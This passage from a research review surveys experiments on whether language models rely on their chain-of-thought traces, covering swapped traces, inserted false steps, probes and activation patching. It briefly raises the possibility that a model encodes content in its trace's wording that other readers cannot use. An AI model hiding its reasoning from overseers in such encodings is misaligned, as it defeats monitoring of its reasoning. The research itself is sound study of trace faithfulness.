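| Everything except the final line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| Relevant sentences from the paragraphs | 47.5 | 51.6 | 32.6 | 38.1 |
| A trace from another question | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
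| A placeholder | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |

When the model was given a trace from another question, its accuracy fell to a small fraction of what it achieved with no trace at all, even though the trace was as long as its own and it still had every paragraph it needed. The model probably took its answer from the unrelated trace's conclusion, although the paper does not categorize these wrong answers. Neither extra positions nor a familiar format can explain the benefit of the model's own trace here, because the unrelated trace provides both.

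Keeping only the final line preserved between 68% and all of the gain over the placeholder. Keeping only the other lines preserved much less for the 4B model (5% on HotpotQA and 27% on MuSiQue), but about two thirds on both datasets for the 14B model. The 14B model's final line and earlier steps must therefore largely duplicate each other, probably because the earlier steps often name the answer already.

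The earlier steps may still be necessary for writing the later ones. In the problem about Leah's chocolates, the line "74 − 35 = 39" is enough to answer from, but the model may have needed to write 74 before it could write that line. Li, Shi and Li's experiment measures only what the model uses to answer once the trace is written.

A list of relevant sentences, cut to the length of the model's trace, worked about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and slightly better on MuSiQue. The researchers chose the sentences using the datasets' relevance labels, so a model couldn't produce such a list unaided. Because the list contains no reasoning, its success suggests that the trace helps on these questions mainly by picking out the right information.

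To see whether a false conclusion could override the paragraphs, the researchers replaced the right answer wherever it appeared in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this made between 40% and 64% of previously right answers wrong. In 28% to 42% of all edited cases, the model answered with the inserted title. As controls, the researchers deleted the step most similar to a necessary sentence, which made 5% to 16% of the right answers wrong, and had a small model reword the trace, which made roughly 1% to 5% wrong. So the false answer caused most of the errors, rather than the editing itself. Deletion is a mild test, though, because it usually leaves the conclusion in place.

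These traces are short, and on questions like these the last line often just states a name or a date. A long mathematical trace may work differently. The dependence also appears in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where removing the trace lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 62.5% to 57.4% and changed 23.9% of the answers. Removing all the paragraphs and keeping the trace changed only 6.9% of the answers.

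### Replacing a single step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a smaller edit to longer traces. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven tests of maths, logic, planning and science. An automatic method flagged steps that seemed to come after the model had settled on its answer. They replaced only one flagged step with the same number of tokens from a trace for another problem, then had the model answer again. As controls, they made the same replacement two steps away from the flagged step and at a random step.

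Across 1,733 traces, removing a flagged step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 2.0 for a neighbouring step and 2.1 for a random one. Even the larger losses are small, which is unsurprising because the rest of the trace remains and may repeat what the missing step contained. The difference between flagged and other steps is barely statistically significant.

Replacing the flagged steps had opposite effects on different tasks, which can't be seen in the researchers' average. It lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, where the model has to follow a chain of rules through a network of categories and, as the researchers point out, each step depends tightly on others. It raised accuracy by 9.7 points on a test of tracking shuffled objects. The researchers conclude that models actively ignore the flagged steps, but if that were so, replacing them would have had no effect. Some late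 steps were helping, and others were apparently lowering accuracy.

Cutting the trace off gave similar results, and they show that whether the end of a trace is padding depends on the task. On object tracking and logical deduction, accuracy was 7.7 to 8.0 points higher when the researchers cut at a flagged step than when they cut at a nearby one. On competition maths and graduate-level science, the location of the cut made almost no difference. On PrOntoQA, accuracy was lower when they cut at the flagged step, but the difference could be due to chance.

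### Handing a trace to a weaker model

A model may get something from its own trace that no other reader could, such as a code in the wording. Giving the trace to a different model can test for content that others can use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave traces from 12 reasoning models to two weaker models, Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. The weak model received increasingly long portions of each trace, from the first few per cent to the whole, and each time it continued the reasoning and answered. All the traces had reached the right answer.

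The table compares the weak models' unaided accuracy with their accuracy when given partial traces, averaged over both models and all partial-trace lengths. The range covers 11 of the 12 models that wrote the traces.

| Test | Phi-3-Mini alone | Llama-3.2-1B alone | With partial traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 | 20.5 | 34.2–60.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.0 | 25.3 | 47.3–67.1 |
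| LSAT (law-school admission puzzles) | 20.3 | 19.8 | 40.6–56.5 |

Without the traces, the weak models scored close to chance on the two multiple-choice tests, so the traces must have helped them a great deal. The size of the gain is less certain, because the traces come only from problems that strong models had solved, which may be easier than average, and the longest portions contain the answer. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only portions that stop before the right answer first appears. The 12 models ranked in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, but this doesn't show how much of the gain remained. A trace from another problem would have been a useful control here as well.

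A trace may not help another model as much as it helps the model that wrote it, since a strong model can skip steps that a weaker one needs to see. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, but its fairly short traces ranked eleventh for usefulness to the weak models. Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces were much longer and ranked first.

The study used wrong traces in a separate experiment, where the weak models judged whether a trace was correct. In one version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error in the middle of a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer. Phi-3-Mini could solve only about a fifth of the MATH problems itself, but it distinguished the altered traces from correct ones with 86.5% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of trace. On GPQA its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader can check arithmetic from the trace alone, but checking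 a scientific claim takes knowledge that Phi-3-Mini seems to lack. This experiment measures whether a weak model notices an error, not whether it would follow the error to a wrong answer.

### When intermediate values appear

Researchers can also check whether a model's internal state contains the results written in its trace. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave nine open models small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, what is A?" The models copied out the equations, worked out B = 5, and then used it to reach A = 6. For each token position and layer, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a variable's value from the model's internal state.

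Before the trace began, the best probes recovered the final answer in only 18% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. They recovered B, which takes a single addition, in 29% to 67%. Once the model was writing its trace, the best probes recovered both values at least 93% of the time. When a problem included an extra equation that the answer didn't need, the probes never reliably recovered that equation's value. The models had evidently started the first sum while reading the problem, but they completed the calculation as they wrote.

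A probe can show that a value is present in a model's internal states without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, Kudo and colleagues copied Qwen2.5-7B's internal states from one problem into its run on another. When they replaced states at positions in the trace, the final answer often switched to the answer to the first problem. Replacing states at the problem statement had little effect. The states with the most effect were at the latest equation containing the value needed next, so each step drew mainly on what the model had recently written.

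These are single-digit sums that the models solved almost perfectly with a trace, and a linear probe can miss a value that the model stores in a more complicated way. Models also don't always need to write intermediate values down, since some can compute them at filler dots when they can't write them. But these models' answers did come from the trace when they wrote one.

### Edits the model would never have written

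Editing a trace may lower accuracy just because the model would never have written the edited text, a risk that Wang and Reid's check of reworded traces showed clearly. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) raise the related objection in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* that changing numbers or operators may disturb how the model processes traces in general, as well as altering what the edited trace means.

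One experiment inserted internal activations from a run with a trace into a run without one, just before the answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, this moved the output on word problems towards what the model produced with a trace. Activations from a different question had a weaker effect of the same kind, and random ones had none. The effect of a trace on this model's activations therefore seems to be partly specific to the question and partly general, and the general part is consistent with a benefit from format.

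Researchers can also avoid strange text by having the model write the bad trace itself. Li, Shi and Li had models reason from only the irrelevant paragraphs, then gave them all the paragraphs when it was time to answer. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B scored 16.1% with these traces, compared with 41.5% with no trace, and Qwen3-14B scored 13.9%, compared with 43.6%. No one edited the traces, so clumsy editing can't explain the lower scores, although the models would have been unlikely to write these traces if they had seen the relevant paragraphs.

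### Corrections that look like indifference

The mistake test that Lanham and colleagues used can miss a trace's influence when the model corrects the inserted error. Suppose an experimenter changes "32 + 42 = 74" to "32 + 42 = 76" in the problem about Leah. If the model continues with "wait, that should be 74" and answers 39, a simple count of changed answers would show no influence, even though the model wrote the correction in response to the false step.

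Li, Shi and Li tested how a model answers when its trace and the evidence disagree. They edited the evidence paragraphs to support a different answer, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and had the model write a trace from both the original and edited versions. Then they paired each trace with the other version of the paragraphs. In one arrangement, the trace was in the model's own thinking block and the model answered immediately after it. In the other, a new request supplied the same trace as ordinary text, followed by the evidence. The model did no further reasoning in either arrangement.

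The table shows how much a trace raised accuracy when it agreed with the evidence, and how often the model followed the trace when the two conflicted.

| Test and model | Gain in points, own thinking | Gain in points, new request | Follows wrong trace (%), own thinking | Follows wrong trace (%), new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 | 4.7 | 69.4 | 15.9 |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 | 8.3 | 77.6 | 19.8 |
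| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 3.7 | 72.2 | 34.0 |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 13.7 | 11.1 | 82.6 | 31.1 |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 14.4 | 19.0 | 75.8 | 27.7 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 9.6 | 79.8 | 52.3 |

With a new request, gpt-oss-20b rejected most of the wrong traces on HotpotQA, but the right ones helped it exactly as much as before. An experimenter who only inserted false conclusions would therefore have decided that the model hardly used its trace, while only deleting traces would have shown no difference between the two arrangements.

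Much of the difference comes from the order of the text. When the new request put the evidence before the trace, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B followed the evidence 27 to 37 points less often. Telling Qwen3-14B to check its trace against the evidence made no difference if it then had to answer at once. But when it could write new reasoning, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the trace in 4.4% of the HotpotQA conflicts and the evidence in 86.6%. So a reasoning model can override a false step far more often when it is free to keep writing than when it must answer immediately. To interpret an unchanged answer, an experimenter needs to read what the model wrote after the edit, or stop it from writing more.

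### Why a swapped trace can be harmless in one model and ruinous in another

The maze models trained on swapped traces found 83.3% of paths on Wilson mazes, while Qwen3-4B's score on HotpotQA fell from 41.8% to 7.2% when it received a trace from another question. These results are compatible because the models had learned to use traces differently.

The swapped traces contained no information about the path, so the maze models had to learn to find the path without them. In ordinary training data, the steps before an answer usually lead to it and often state it. A model trained on such data learns to rely on those steps, and will follow a trace even when it belongs to another question.

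Editing a trace at answer time therefore shows that its content helps cause that model's answers, but not that every model needs such content for the same task. If this account is right, a maze model trained on correct traces should also fail when someone swaps its trace just before it answers, while a model trained on swapped traces should hardly be affected.
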